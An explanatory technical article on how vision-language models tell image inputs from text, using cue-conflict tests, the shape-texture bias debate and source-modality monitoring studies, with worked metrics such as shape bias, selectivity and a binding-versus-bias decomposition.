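# Cue conflicts between semantic content and explicit markers in multimodal models

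## How images and text reach the model, and what tells them apart

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. One prompt can hold several inputs, and the user can ask about any of them. Take a prompt with a photo of a dog, the caption "a person riding a horse", and the question "What is in the caption?" The right answer is the person on the horse. The caption is false of the photo, but the question is about the caption, so that doesn't matter. What the model needs is some way of telling which part of its input the word "caption" refers to. Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2026), in *Source-Modality Monitoring in Vision-Language Models*, call the ability to track and report which input a piece of information came from source-modality monitoring. ("Modality" is the field's word for a kind of input, such as image, text or sound.)

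A multimodal model can use two kinds of evidence to tell images from text. Prompts usually contain explicit markers, such as the word "Caption:" or special tokens around the photo. The model also represents images differently from sentences, whatever markers surround them. A cue is any property of the input from which a model can infer an answer. These two cues normally agree, so ordinary inputs can't show which one a model relies on. Researchers therefore build cue conflicts, which are test inputs in which normally matching cues point to different answers. Using such inputs, Hua and colleagues found that the nature of an input tends to outweigh its label, at least when the inputs differ as much as a photo and a sentence do.

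### From a photo to tokens

The language model inside a VLM receives text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. It looks up a vector for each token, a list of numbers called an embedding. Images have no entries in this lookup table, so other components have to compute vectors for them. According to *Zamba2-VL Technical Report* (Shapourian, Hejazi et al., 2026), almost all competitive VLMs use the same design: a vision encoder extracts features from the image, a small connector converts them, and a pretrained language model takes in the result along with the text.

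In *Qwen2-VL* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2024), the encoder cuts a photo of 224 by 224 pixels into 256 square patches, 14 pixels wide and arranged in 16 rows of 16, and computes a feature vector for each. The connector then merges every two-by-two block of neighbouring vectors into one, leaving 64 vectors, each as long as a word's embedding. Adding one special token before them and one after brings the total to 66. The successor model, described in *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), also uses 14-pixel patches and merges their vectors in groups of four. Google's Gemma 3 works with larger images, of 896 by 896 pixels. According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), it divides each image into 4,096 patches and averages them down to 256 image tokens.

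The connector can be very simple. In LLaVA, an early open VLM, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, used a single matrix:

Z = g(X), H = W · Z

Here X is the image, g the encoder, Z the features it produces, W a matrix learned in training, and H the image tokens. The design guarantees only that H has the same dimensions as the word embeddings. What the vectors contain depends on training. In the first stage, Liu and colleagues froze the encoder and the language model and adjusted only W, to make the language model more likely to produce the correct caption. This pushes H towards vectors the language model can use. It doesn't require an image token to match the embedding of any word, and the pipeline never converts the dog in the image into the word "dog".

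InstructBLIP, another early VLM, instead uses a connector (a Q-Former) that extracts image features according to the instruction, so the same photo can produce different tokens when the request is worded differently (*MMNeuron*, 2024).

The last step is to insert the image tokens at the right position in the text, which software usually does with a placeholder. For Qwen2.5-VL, *Long-range Modeling and Processing of Multimodal Event Sequences* (2026) describes a placeholder token that marks the image's position until the encoder's vectors replace it. The language model then processes a single sequence of vectors, some computed from pixels and some looked up from words, and treats them all in the same way.

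### Layers, attention and hidden states

The sequence passes through a stack of layers, 34 in the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3. Each token has a hidden state, a vector that represents it, and each layer computes new hidden states from the old ones. Part of that computation is attention, which brings a weighted mixture of information from other tokens into each token's new hidden state. The weights depend on how well the tokens match.

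In most VLMs, a text token can draw only on the tokens before it. *What's in the Image?* (2024) explains that when a prompt opens with an image, information flows from the image to the question and from both to the answer, but never from the question back to the image. If the photo comes first in the dog prompt, the caption's hidden states can carry information about the dog, but the photo's cannot carry information about the horse. If the caption comes first, the reverse is true. The same rule applies to markers, so a token that marks the start of an image can influence the image tokens, while one that marks the end can affect only what comes after the image.

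In some newer designs, such as Qwen3-VL, features from several layers of the vision encoder also enter the language model at several of its layers (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025). The language model therefore receives evidence more than once that a stretch of input is an image.

After a few layers, the hidden state at the word "horse" may also contain other information, such as that "Caption:" stood before it or that the photo next to it shows a dog. Researchers usually test for a given piece of information with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on hidden states. To test for "image or text", a researcher collects hidden states h from tokens whose type is known and fits a weight vector w and an offset b so that w · h + b is positive for image tokens and negative for text tokens. If the rule also works on hidden states that were not used in the fitting, they contain the information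 in a form that a weighted sum can extract. A common control is to shuffle the labels and fit again, because a probe that still succeeds has learned the quirks of the sample.

Even a perfect probe can show only that the hidden states contain some information, not that the model uses it to answer. To show that the model uses it, one has to change the hidden states and see whether the output changes.

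### Markers

A marker is an explicit sign of what an input is. For images the usual marker is a pair of wrapper tokens, special tokens that show where the image begins and ends. Wang and colleagues added theirs to distinguish vision from text inputs, and Shapourian and colleagues give the same reason for the pair in Zamba2-VL. Hua and colleagues print one of their raw prompts for Gemma 3. With the dog and the horse put into it, the language model receives these pieces in this order:

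| Piece of the prompt | What it is |
|---|---|
| Tokens that open the sequence and the user's turn | Chat format |
| A start-of-image token | Marker |
| 256 image tokens computed from the dog photo | Content |
| An end-of-image token | Marker |
| "Caption:" | Marker |
| "a person riding a horse." | Content |
| "Question: What is in the caption?" | The question |
| "Answer the question with a short sentence." | Instruction |
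| Tokens that close the user's turn and open the model's, then "Answer:" | Chat format |

One of the two markers in this prompt, the start-of-image token, is a special entry in the model's vocabulary meant to appear next to images. The other, "Caption:", is ordinary text that the experimenters typed. Only a full stop and a new line mark the end of the caption.

Families of models differ in how they mark images, and Hua and colleagues chose their 11 open models partly for that reason.

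| Input | Before it | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Image in Qwen2.5-VL | A vision-start token | A vision-end token |
| Image in InternVL3 | An opening image tag | A closing image tag |
| Image in Gemma 3 | A start-of-image token | An end-of-image token |
| Image in LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP or LLaVA-OneVision | No wrapper token | No wrapper token |
| Caption, in every family | The word "Caption:" | Nothing |

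Some image tags in a prompt are only placeholders that reserve a place for the image and never reach the language model. The format that Hugging Face, which hosts the models and their code, gives for LLaVA-1.5 puts such a tag after "USER:" and before a line break and the user's text. Image tokens replace the tag, so the model never processes it as a sign that an image is coming. For InternVL, the code in vLLM, a program for running models, also replaces the image tag, but it puts an opening and a closing tag around the image tokens, and these stay in the input. In Gemma 3, the start-of-image token is both placeholder and marker. Users write it wherever they want an image, and the code in MaxText, a library for training and running models, expands it into the start token, the places for the image tokens, and the end token.

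Not all models use wrapper tokens. *Penguin-VL* (2026) puts a plain line break between consecutive images and between the last image and the text. The line break marks the boundary but does not indicate whether what comes before or after it is an image or text.

### Content cues, and what "semantic" means here

A content cue is evidence in an input's own tokens of what kind of input it is. The dog photo reaches the language model as vectors from a vision encoder, and the caption as vectors from the word embedding table. If these vectors differ enough, the model can distinguish the photo from the caption without any markers. Inputs that the model can distinguish this way are distributionally distinct.

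Hua and colleagues call the information in markers "syntactic" or "symbolic" and the information in content "semantic" or "distributional". Here "semantic" refers to the kind of input, image or text, and not to its topic. A photo of a dog therefore gives the same content cue as a photo of a horse, and a caption is text whatever it describes.

Content cues also have a limit, as the table of the Gemma 3 prompt shows. The photo is the only image in the prompt, so knowing whether each token is image or text would be enough to find "the image". But the caption, the question and the instruction are all text, so that knowledge isn't enough to find the caption, and the model has to rely more on the marker.

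Token position is a further signal, separate from both markers and content. Qwen2-VL gives each token three position numbers, for time, height and width. For a text token, the three are equal. For the tokens of one image, the time number stays fixed while height and width vary with the place in the picture. Deleting the wrapper tokens from a model of this design leaves the pattern untouched, and the model could in principle use it to recognise an image. In InstructBLIP, image tokens always come at the start of the sequence, so position alone could be enough to identify them. Hua and colleagues divide the evidence into markers and content, but when a model keeps performing without its markers, position may be part of the reason.

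### Binding and source monitoring

Linking a word or role, such as "image", to the particular content it refers to is called binding. Hua and colleagues take the term from Paul Smolensky, who in 1990 proposed a way for a neural network to do it with vectors alone. Each role gets a vector and so does each piece of content. The network multiplies every content vector with its role vector (an outer product, which gives a table of numbers) and adds up the results. For the dog prompt:

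T = dog ⊗ image + horse ⊗ caption

We multiply T by the vector for "caption" to find what the caption contains. If the role vectors have length one and are at right angles to each other, the dog term vanishes and the horse remains. The scheme is useful even if a VLM doesn't carry out exactly this sum, because it separates two possible errors. The model may attach content to the wrong role, or it may attach the content correctly and then look up the wrong role when answering a question.

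The roles in Smolensky's scheme are arbitrary, so "caption" could be renamed "x" or "slot 7" without changing the arithmetic. Hua and colleagues argue that source-modality monitoring differs from textbook binding in this respect, because some inputs are images whether or not anyone has tagged them. They argue that this also matters in practice, because people will ask AI agents about "yesterday's meeting" or "the discussion about dinner plans", and no designer can tag every such thing in advance, so an agent will have to recognise each one by its characteristics.

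The other half of the name comes from research on human memory. Marcia Johnson, Shahin Hashtroudi and Stephen Lindsay set out the idea of source monitoring in a 1993 review of that title. People often need to know whether they saw something happen, heard about it, or only imagined it. On their account, a memory rarely has a label that gives its source, so people mostly judge the source from qualities of the memory, such as how much visual detail it has. This leads to characteristic mistakes, such as taking a vividly imagined event for one they saw. A model that relies more on content cues than on markers is similar. The parallel is limited because a person has only the memory to go on, while a VLM still has the photo and the caption in its prompt when it answers. Hua and colleagues study only how models track the source of information in the prompt, not whether they can trace a fact back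 to their training data.

### Three conflicts that look alike

Making markers and content conflict tests which one a model uses to identify its inputs. For example, a researcher can put "Caption:" before the dog's image tokens, put the image wrapper tokens around the words "a person riding a horse", and then ask, "What is in the caption?" The model will describe the dog if it relies on markers and the horse if it relies on content.

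The original dog prompt has no such conflict. Its markers and content both identify the photo as the image and the sentence as the caption, and the two sources disagree only about the animal. The question determines what such a test measures. "What is in the caption?" has a right answer because it names a source, so it tests whether the model can report that source. "Which animal is it?" names no source, so "dog" and "horse" are each supported by one of the two. The model's answer then shows its modality preference, meaning which source it follows when the question doesn't specify one. Hua and colleagues point out that most earlier work on conflicting images and texts used questions that either source could answer, or looked mainly at the image side.

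A false label makes a claim about another input. For example, an experimenter hangs a sign reading "horse" around a dog's neck, or writes "This is a photo of a horse" under the dog's photo, and asks the model what animal the photo shows. The photo determines the correct answer, and the experiment tests whether a false statement about something can change what the model reports about it.

One prompt can contain more than one of these conflicts. Any test of markers against content also needs two different messages. If the photo and the caption both showed a dog, the answer "a dog" would not reveal which one the model had used. A caption next to a photo is even harder to classify, because people normally read captions as descriptions of the picture. If the model is asked "What is in the image?" and replies "a person riding a horse", which matches the caption but not the photo, it may have mistaken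 the caption for the image. Or it may have distinguished the two correctly and relied on the caption as a description of the photo. Telling these cases apart requires changing the prompt or examining the hidden states.

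## Cue-conflict tests and what they can show

In ordinary photos, an animal with a cat's outline also has a cat's fur, so a model that recognises cats by outline and one that recognises them by fur will give the same answers. A tester can tell the two models apart with an image that has a cat's outline and an elephant's skin. If a model answers "cat", it presumably went by the outline, and if it answers "elephant", by the skin. Swapping the markers in the dog prompt follows the same logic. Since 2018, researchers have disputed how much such answers reveal, mostly because of one experiment on shape and texture. Most of the objections to that experiment also apply to other cues.

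### The shape-texture experiment

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) compared people with four convolutional neural networks (CNNs), then the standard image classifiers. The networks had learned from ImageNet, a large collection of photos sorted into 1,000 categories. The researchers began with the simplest test, which shows one cue at a time. The networks did much worse than people on black silhouettes, and the difference was larger on images reduced to edges. But the networks had never seen such images in training, so they may have failed because the images were unfamiliar rather than because the networks made little use of shape. Conflict images avoid some of this problem because they look more like photos.

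Geirhos and colleagues made the cue-conflict images with style transfer, a technique that repaints one image with the surface patterns of another. The shapes came from 160 photos of objects on a white background, ten for each of 16 categories such as cat, car and oven. The textures came from 48 close-ups, three per category, of things like animal skin or, for man-made objects, many bottles side by side. All four networks classified every source image correctly. The researchers generated five images for each pairing of a shape category with a texture category, or 1,280 in total. They excluded from the analysis the 80 images whose shape and texture came from the same category.

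Ten people saw each image for a fraction of a second and then clicked on one of 16 icons. They were told there was no right or wrong answer. Of the answers that matched one of the two cues, 95.9% matched the shape. For ResNet-50, a widely used CNN, the figure was 22.1%, and for the other three networks it ranged from 17.2% to 42.9%.

Geirhos and colleagues then gave every ImageNet photo the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the category. A ResNet-50 trained on these images chose the shape 81% of the time. Since the architecture was the same, the preference for texture must have come largely from the training data.

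The retrained network was also more robust to most kinds of image distortion, which Geirhos and colleagues attributed to its use of shape. But *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* (2021) found that training on edge maps also increased the preference for shape without consistently making networks more robust. Repainting images adds variety to the training data, and that alone could explain the earlier gain in robustness.

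### What the shape-bias score leaves out

The percentages above are values of a score called shape bias:

shape bias = S / (S + T)

Shape bias is S / (S + T), where S is the number of answers that match the shape and T the number that match the texture. Suppose a model sees 1,200 conflict images and gives 600 shape answers, 200 texture answers and 400 that match neither. Its shape bias is 600 / 800, or 75%. A second model gives 60 shape answers, 20 texture answers and 1,120 that match neither. Its shape bias is 60 / 80, also 75%, even though it hardly recognises anything. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) make this objection, along with several others, in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*.

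The score can even rise as a model gets worse. If the first model deteriorates to 450 shape answers and 50 texture answers, its shape bias rises to 90%, although it recognises fewer shapes than before. When Kim and colleagues stored the weights of several ResNets with less and less numerical precision, accuracy on ordinary photos fell while shape bias on the conflict images rose.

A partial remedy is to report cue accuracy as well. Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) use this term in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* for the share of all images on which the answer matches either cue. It is 67% for the first invented model and 7% for the second. The same caution applies to selectivity, the score Hua and colleagues use for questions about a named source, because it also counts only valid answers.

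### How much of each cue the image contains

Style transfer spreads the texture over the whole picture, while the shape takes up only part of it. Wolff and Wolff (2022), in *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, suspected that this imbalance explained much of the result.

Wolff and Wolff first tested the idea on simple drawings. They trained a small CNN on classes that each combined two features, such as a plus sign and a blue circle, and then tested it on images that mixed features from different classes. The network tended to classify these images by the feature that covered more pixels. When they made the large features small and the small ones large, the order of influence reversed. Whether a feature was a shape, a texture or a colour made no consistent difference. Features had less influence if they varied more in training or appeared in fewer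 images of their class.

They then went back and changed only the original conflict images, using the same ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 throughout. The last column of this table is the product of the two columns before it.

| Test images | Shape bias | Answers matching either cue | Shape answers among all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 21.4% | 65.8% | 14% |
| Background masked | 66.3% | 66.3% | 44% |
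| Masked and shrunk to 50% | 87.7% | 57.1% | 50% |
| Masked and shrunk to 25% | 89.1% | 42.7% | 38% |

Masking the background alone turned a strong preference for texture into a preference for shape, without changing the share of valid answers. Shrinking the object raised the shape bias score further, as Wolff and Wolff had predicted, because the textured area shrinks with the square of the object's size, while the length of the outline shrinks only in proportion to it. The last row also shows a weakness of the score, since shape bias is highest there even though the network named the shape less often than it did at half size.

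Masking weakens one cue, but the white background also strengthens the other by making the outline stand out, so it would be a mistake to treat 66% as the corrected value. I doubt a correct value exists, because the number depends on the images as much as on the network.

Wolff and Wolff propose predicting preference as signal minus noise, with pixel count as the signal. Their formula has no units or weights, so it gives the direction of an effect but not its size. The general idea seems to extend beyond CNNs. *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision Language Models* (2026) tests CLIP, a model that matches images with texts and supplies the vision encoder of many VLMs. The test images had written words and colours that conflicted, such as a green "STOP" sign. CLIP relied on the word for signs with prominent text and on the colour for icons and strongly coloured areas.

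### Removing a cue instead of opposing it

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object that the texture cue also contained colour and pieces of outline, so a network that answered "chair" to a boat covered in chair texture may have recognised parts of chairs. They also point out that the human participants answered by clicking on icons, which show outlines and may have biased their answers towards shape.

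Their main objection is that preference differs from reliance. A model may follow the more conspicuous cue in a conflict and still perform well without it. To measure reliance, Burgert and colleagues took ordinary photos, weakened one cue at a time and measured the remaining accuracy. They disrupted shape by cutting each photo into a grid and shuffling the pieces. A three-by-three grid breaks up the overall outline, and a six-by-six grid also breaks up the parts. For texture, they used a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps most edges. Twenty people and 12 networks classified the photos, and the people chose from written category names this time. The table gives the percentage of original accuracy that remained.

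| | Shuffled, 3 × 3 | Shuffled, 6 × 6 | Texture smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 |
| CLIP | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs depend mostly on local shape (the form of an object's parts) and that better training reduces this dependence. The comparison between columns is weaker than it looks because, by their measurements, the smoothing filter left about half of the texture signal, while the finer shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape signal. That difference in how much signal was removed probably explains some of the gap between 27.6 and 79.5. Shuffling also creates artificial edges between the pieces, as Burgert and colleagues acknowledge.

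The result is also compatible with the original one. A network may prefer texture when both cues are present and fall back on shape when texture is absent. A conflict test would then correctly show a preference for texture, and a suppression test would correctly show little reliance on it.

Comparisons down a column are safer, because people and networks were tested on the same altered photos. The ResNet-50 with basic training lost far more accuracy than people did under every manipulation in the table, so it used images differently. Reliance on a cue also depends on the task. Networks trained on aerial and satellite images lost much more accuracy without texture, which makes sense when the categories include fields and residential areas.

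### Rebuilding the stimuli

Kim and colleagues tested whether people can identify both cues in the conflict images. They asked 88 people to name the shape in some images and the texture in others. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement between people was 0.73 for shape and only 0.29 for texture. If people often couldn't tell what a texture was, part of the 96% shape bias that humans showed in the original comparison may reflect that difficulty rather than a preference for shape.

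The result also depends on the list of permitted answers. An ImageNet classifier chooses among 1,000 categories. If its first choice is "rabbit" and its second is "cat", a scorer that accepts only "cat" and "dog" will record its answer as "cat". Kim and colleagues report that, over the full set of categories, ImageNet-trained CNNs named the shape in 4% of the conflict images and the texture in 21%. With a restricted list, the figures were 20% and 30%. The shape bias calculated from these averages is 16% with the full set and 40% with the restricted list, for the same networks and images.

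Their replacement, REFINED-BIAS, drops the conflict altogether. It has 6,000 images that each present one cue in as pure a form as possible. Ten categories, such as clock and hourglass, test shape, and another ten, such as strawberry and brain coral, test texture. The score for each cue depends on where the right category comes in the network's full ranking:

sensitivity = average of 1 / rank

The score is the reciprocal of the rank, so first place earns 1, second place 1/2 and hundredth place 1/100. Each network gets separate sensitivities for shape and texture, and its shape preference is its shape sensitivity divided by the sum of the two. The separate sensitivities distinguish networks that are poor at both from those that are good at both, which could previously be confused. On this test, a standard ResNet-50 has a texture preference of 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the old images.

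The new benchmark also has problems. Its shape categories differ from its texture categories, so a network that simply finds clocks easier to recognize than strawberries would appear to prefer shape. Kim and colleagues also defend the benchmark partly by pointing out that it gives expected results, such as a stronger shape preference after training on distorted textures. This argument is awkward because the benchmark is meant to check such expectations.

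Wolff and Wolff obtained almost the same figure as Geirhos and colleagues on the unmodified images, so the original measurement holds up. Nobody has overturned the finding that training data can shift the preference a long way. But the later experiments undermine the inference from those images that CNNs prefer texture in general.

### Shape and texture in vision-language models

Gavrikov and colleagues gave the same conflict images to a range of VLMs from 2023 and 2024. In one task the model chose a category from a lettered list, and in the other it wrote a short description. Shape bias averaged 61.6% and cue accuracy 78.9% for the lists, compared with 63.9% and 71.0% for the descriptions. The models favoured shape, but much less than people do. GPT-4V refused to answer about 10% of the list questions, which lowered its cue accuracy but didn't affect its shape bias, because shape bias is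 calculated only from answers that match the shape or the texture.

Gavrikov and colleagues suggest that adding language moves models towards shape, but their direct comparisons give little support for a general shift. They compared 11 VLMs with the vision encoders those VLMs use. Six VLMs had a lower shape bias than their encoder, by 0.2 to 9.5 percentage points. Only four of the 11 differences were statistically significant, two in each direction. The language model does affect how strongly a VLM favours shape, but the effect varies from model to model.

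The model also seems to settle the conflict rather completely. Gavrikov and colleagues examined the probabilities of three VLMs and found that nearly all the probability went to a single option. For LLaVA-NeXT 7B, shape and texture were the two most likely options in only 17.7% of cases. The answer therefore gives little sign that the model had evidence for any other option.

Prompts can steer the preference, within limits. Asking for the texture changed the answers more than asking for the shape did, perhaps because the models already leaned towards shape. Gavrikov and colleagues also had a language model search for effective prompts automatically. These prompts moved the shape bias of InternVL-Chat 1.1 between 49% and 72%, with little change in cue accuracy, so even with the most effective texture prompt, about half of the valid answers still named the shape. The search used the test images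 themselves, so it doesn't show how well the prompts would work on new images. People also find it hard to disregard shape. When Geirhos and colleagues told observers to ignore the shape and report the texture, the observers' shape bias fell only to about 70%.

Both cues in these tests are inside the image, so the results don't show how a VLM weighs an image against a caption. Problems with the stimuli, including the textured backgrounds, also affect the results.

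### What a sound test needs

An image of a cat with elephant skin has no correct label. A test with such images can measure a model's preference, but calling either answer an error requires an assumption about what the model should do. A robustness test needs a correct answer defined in advance.

Dan (2026), in *CueClash*, does this with computer-generated scenes of coloured blocks. One statement says that a pink cube would fit between two other objects. In the picture the cube is 132 pixels wide and the gap only 60, because the cube is closer to the camera. On the ground the gap is wider than the cube, so the statement is true. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, all at a low reasoning setting, said it was false. Across the benchmark, the misleading cue (here, width in pixels) gives the right answer for exactly half of the statements, and the score is a difference:

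shortcut gap = accuracy where the cue is right − accuracy where the cue is wrong

GPT-5.5 scored 96.0% and 61.0% on the medium difficulty level, a gap of 35 points. A model that only followed the cue would have a gap of 100 points and an overall accuracy of 50%. A model that guessed would have the same accuracy but a gap near zero, so readers can distinguish these failures by looking at the gap and the accuracy together.

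A gap can also arise because the statements with a misleading cue are harder for some other reason. Dan found this problem in two of the five relations he tested. In one, objects touched at a point hidden behind a third object. Without those two relations, the gap was 27 points for GPT-5.5, 21 for Gemini and 12 for Opus. To isolate a cue, researchers therefore need to check what else changed with it, such as the pieces of outline in the texture images.

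Baselines with a single cue are necessary because a model can't follow a cue that it can't read. Geirhos and colleagues checked their source images before blending them, but blending made many of the textures hard to recognise, so the check has to use each cue as it appears in the conflict. Some experiments also have the model estimate a quantity from each cue alone, then use its errors to calculate how much weight each cue should get, as in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026). Dan's baselines instead tested whether the wording gave the answers away and whether the models could do the reasoning. Without the picture, the models scored between 46% and 52%, so the wording didn't give the answers away. When the text gave the positions of the objects and exact definitions of the relations, the three models named above scored 99% to 100%, so they could do the reasoning.

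A cue-conflict test needs to count answers that match neither cue separately, or apply a rule such as Dan's, which scores unreadable answers as wrong. If a model replies "a cat" to the dog prompt after a marker swap, it has followed neither the markers nor the content. Leaving that reply out of the total would hide the possibility that the swap confused the model.

Matching the strength of the cues is the hardest condition to meet for markers and content. Wolff and Wolff could use pixels as a common unit for shapes, textures and colours. A Gemma 3 prompt has 256 image tokens between two wrapper tokens, and nobody has established how many image tokens equal one marker in strength. If the model follows the content in such a conflict, it may tend to rely on content, or it may only be responding to the much larger number of content tokens.

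## Asking a model what one named source says

Interpreting the result of a marker swap requires knowing how well the model does when the markers are intact, which the target-modality retrieval task measures. As in the original dog prompt, an image and a caption disagree and the question names one of them (the target modality), so there is always a correct answer. A model that wrongly describes the dog when asked about the caption has still recognised what is in the photo, but has answered from the wrong source.

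### Single labels and a list of options

Hua, Yun and Pavlick, in *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?* (2025), ran a first version of the task on four 7-billion-parameter VLMs: LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP, Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-OneVision. The pictures came from five labelled datasets. CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet100 and Pascal VOC label the object in a photo, and CUB-Color labels a bird's main colour. For each picture, the researchers drew a false label at random and put it in a caption such as "This is a photo of a deer." The model chose from five options that always included the true and false labels, so a random guess would be right one time in five.

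As a baseline, each model also answered with only one source in the prompt. Adding a conflicting source lowered accuracy for almost every model and dataset, and most wrong answers were the other source's label. A second source that agreed with the first usually raised accuracy, so the length of the prompt doesn't explain the drop.

The models differed in which source they favored. InstructBLIP and LLaVA-OneVision lost far more accuracy on questions about the caption, so they favored the image. LLaVA-1.5 favored the caption on ImageNet100 and CUB-Color. Qwen2.5-VL also favored the caption on both CIFAR datasets, but on Pascal VOC and ImageNet100 it was roughly as accurate on caption questions as on image questions. Hua and colleagues contrast this with a report by Ailin Deng and others that VLMs have "blind faith in text". Deng's group asked only about images, so their test couldn't detect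 a model that ignores captions.

The wording of the captions may have exaggerated the drift toward captions on the image questions. Four of the six templates for object photos call the picture an "image" or a "photo". If the prompt contains "This is an image of a deer" and the question is "What is in the image?", a model may answer "deer" because it accepts the false label, not because it mixes up the two sources.

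### Whole scenes and free answers

For their 2026 study, Hua and colleagues tested 11 models and replaced the labels with full captions from two collections of everyday photos, Flickr30k and MSCOCO. Each photo has five captions of its own and was paired with one from a different photo. Such a caption can fit by accident, since many photos show a man on a bicycle. To avoid this, the researchers used a sentence-embedding model, which turns sentences with similar meanings into vectors that point in similar directions. They then compared the vectors a and b of two captions:

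cosine similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The value is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. A caption qualified only if its similarity to the photo's own captions was below 0.2.

People checked the threshold on 20 image-caption pairs from each similarity range. They found no matching pairs below 0.2, none between 0.2 and 0.4, and 16 above 0.8. Zero matches in 20 pairs is compatible with a true match rate of up to about 14% (at 95% confidence), but a rate that high is unlikely because the adjacent range also had no matches.

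The researchers presented every prompt in two orders, image first and caption first, except with InstructBLIP, whose image tokens always come first. With both orders, a model that always describes whatever comes first will be right only half the time on either question. The researchers also worded each question in two ways, such as "What is in the caption?" and "What does the caption say?"

The models answered in a short sentence of their own, so the researchers couldn't simply look for a matching word. They had another language model, GPT-5.4-mini, judge whether each answer came from the image, the caption or neither. The judge worked from the photo's own captions, not from the photo. For 100 answers, people made the same decision from the same material:

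| People's verdict | Judge: image | Judge: caption | Judge: neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Caption | 1 | 36 | 0 |
| Neither | 9 | 2 | 2 |

The judge and the people agreed on 88 of the 100 answers, and 11 of the 12 disagreements are in the bottom row. The people put 13 answers under "neither", but the judge assigned 11 of those to a source, usually the image. The judge counted 98 answers as valid, and the people counted 87.

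Hua and colleagues trace many of these cases to very brief answers from older models such as LLaVA and InstructBLIP. One of their examples pairs a photo of a girl jumping with the caption "Three people are having a conversation in a living room." When asked about the caption, InstructBLIP answered "people", and the judge counted this as coming from the image, although the word fits the caption at least as well.

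The judge also made mistakes with strong models. Gemma-3-12B correctly described a photo of a woman in blue and a man on a sidewalk, but the judge attributed the answer to a caption about a man walking past a beer poster. If a model has few recorded errors, such misjudgements could make up a good part of them.

### Valid responses and selectivity

Let N be the number of answers, R the number that report the requested source, and O the number that report the other one. The 2026 study uses two scores:

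valid-response rate = (R + O) / N

selectivity = (R − O) / (R + O)

Suppose a model gives 100 answers, of which 80 come from the requested source, 15 from the other and 5 from neither. Its valid-response rate is 0.95 and its selectivity is (80 − 15) / 95 = 0.68. The model chose the requested source in 84% of its valid answers, and selectivity is twice that share minus one, so a model that picks a source at random scores 0 rather than 0.5. Like shape bias, selectivity leaves out invalid answers, so it should be read alongside the valid-response rate.

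Most models gave valid answers nearly all the time, and some even did slightly better with conflicting sources than with one source. Hua and colleagues suggest that a conflict prompts more specific answers. The judge's instructions may also have contributed. When there was one source, the judge decided whether the answer matched it. When there were two, the judge decided which one the answer was mainly based on. An answer that matches neither source well can fail the first test and still pass the second.

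Ten of the 11 models had positive selectivity. Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-32B scored close to the maximum of 1, while many of the smaller models often reported the wrong source. Even Qwen2.5-VL-32B made some mistakes. When asked what the caption said, it once quoted a slogan from a building in the photo, "pain is temporary, quitting lasts forever". It had evidently interpreted "caption" as the writing in the picture.

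On another prompt, the same model combined the two sources, describing someone in blue sweeping the street (from the photo) while people passed a tourist information building (from the caption). The judge chose "neither", so this answer lowered the valid-response rate but did not affect selectivity. Selectivity therefore does not measure this kind of blending, which is one of the clearest ways a model can fail to keep two sources apart.

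InstructBLIP-7B was the only model to score below zero, so it reported the wrong source more often than the right one. Hua and colleagues suspect a constant bias caused by the fixed position of its image tokens, but the next calculation shows that a constant bias can't produce a negative score so easily.

### Separating binding from bias

A model can report the wrong source because it doesn't connect the word "caption" with the caption, or because it leans toward images whatever the question is. Neither study by Hua and colleagues separates these two causes numerically, but it takes only simple arithmetic. The first step is to calculate selectivity separately for questions about the image and questions about the caption:

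binding = (S_image + S_caption) / 2

bias toward the image = (S_image − S_caption) / 2

To see why this works, let p be the share of valid answers that describe the image when the question is about the image, and q the share that describe the image when the question is about the caption. Then S_image = 2p − 1 and S_caption = 1 − 2q, which gives:

binding = p − q

bias toward the image = p + q − 1

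Binding is therefore the change in the share of image answers when the question names the image instead of the caption. If a model describes the image 90% of the time whichever source the question names, its two selectivity scores are 0.8 and −0.8, its binding is 0 and its bias is 0.8. A model that always describes the named source has a binding of 1 and a bias of 0.

A constant bias adds as much to one score as it takes from the other, so it gives an average of zero and can't by itself explain InstructBLIP's negative score. InstructBLIP may have given more valid answers to one question than to the other. For example, a model might describe the image in 80% of its valid answers to either question. If 50 of its 100 answers about images and 80 of its 100 answers about captions are valid, pooling them gives 56 right and 74 wrong, a selectivity of −0.14. InstructBLIP did give an unusual number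 of invalid answers. The judge's tendency to assign short answers to the image could also have lowered InstructBLIP's score on captions. Separate scores for the two questions would help show why the average is negative.

The 2025 study reports Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy on both questions. The last two columns below count every wrong answer as coming from the other source. Some wrong answers came from neither source, so the true binding is probably a little higher.

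| Dataset | Correct about the image | Correct about the caption | Binding | Bias toward the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC | 91.7% | 86.0% | 0.78 | 0.06 |
| ImageNet100 | 88.3% | 86.6% | 0.75 | 0.02 |
| CUB-Color | 59.4% | 78.1% | 0.38 | −0.19 |
| CIFAR-10 | 34.5% | 98.3% | 0.33 | −0.64 |
| CIFAR-100 | 31.4% | 98.4% | 0.30 | −0.67 |

The model answered 98% of questions about CIFAR captions correctly, but it also gave the caption's label for most questions about the image, so much of that accuracy reflects a bias toward the caption rather than control. The model may still know which source a question names, despite its low binding. CIFAR photos are only 32 pixels wide, and a model that can't make out a photo may fall back on the caption.

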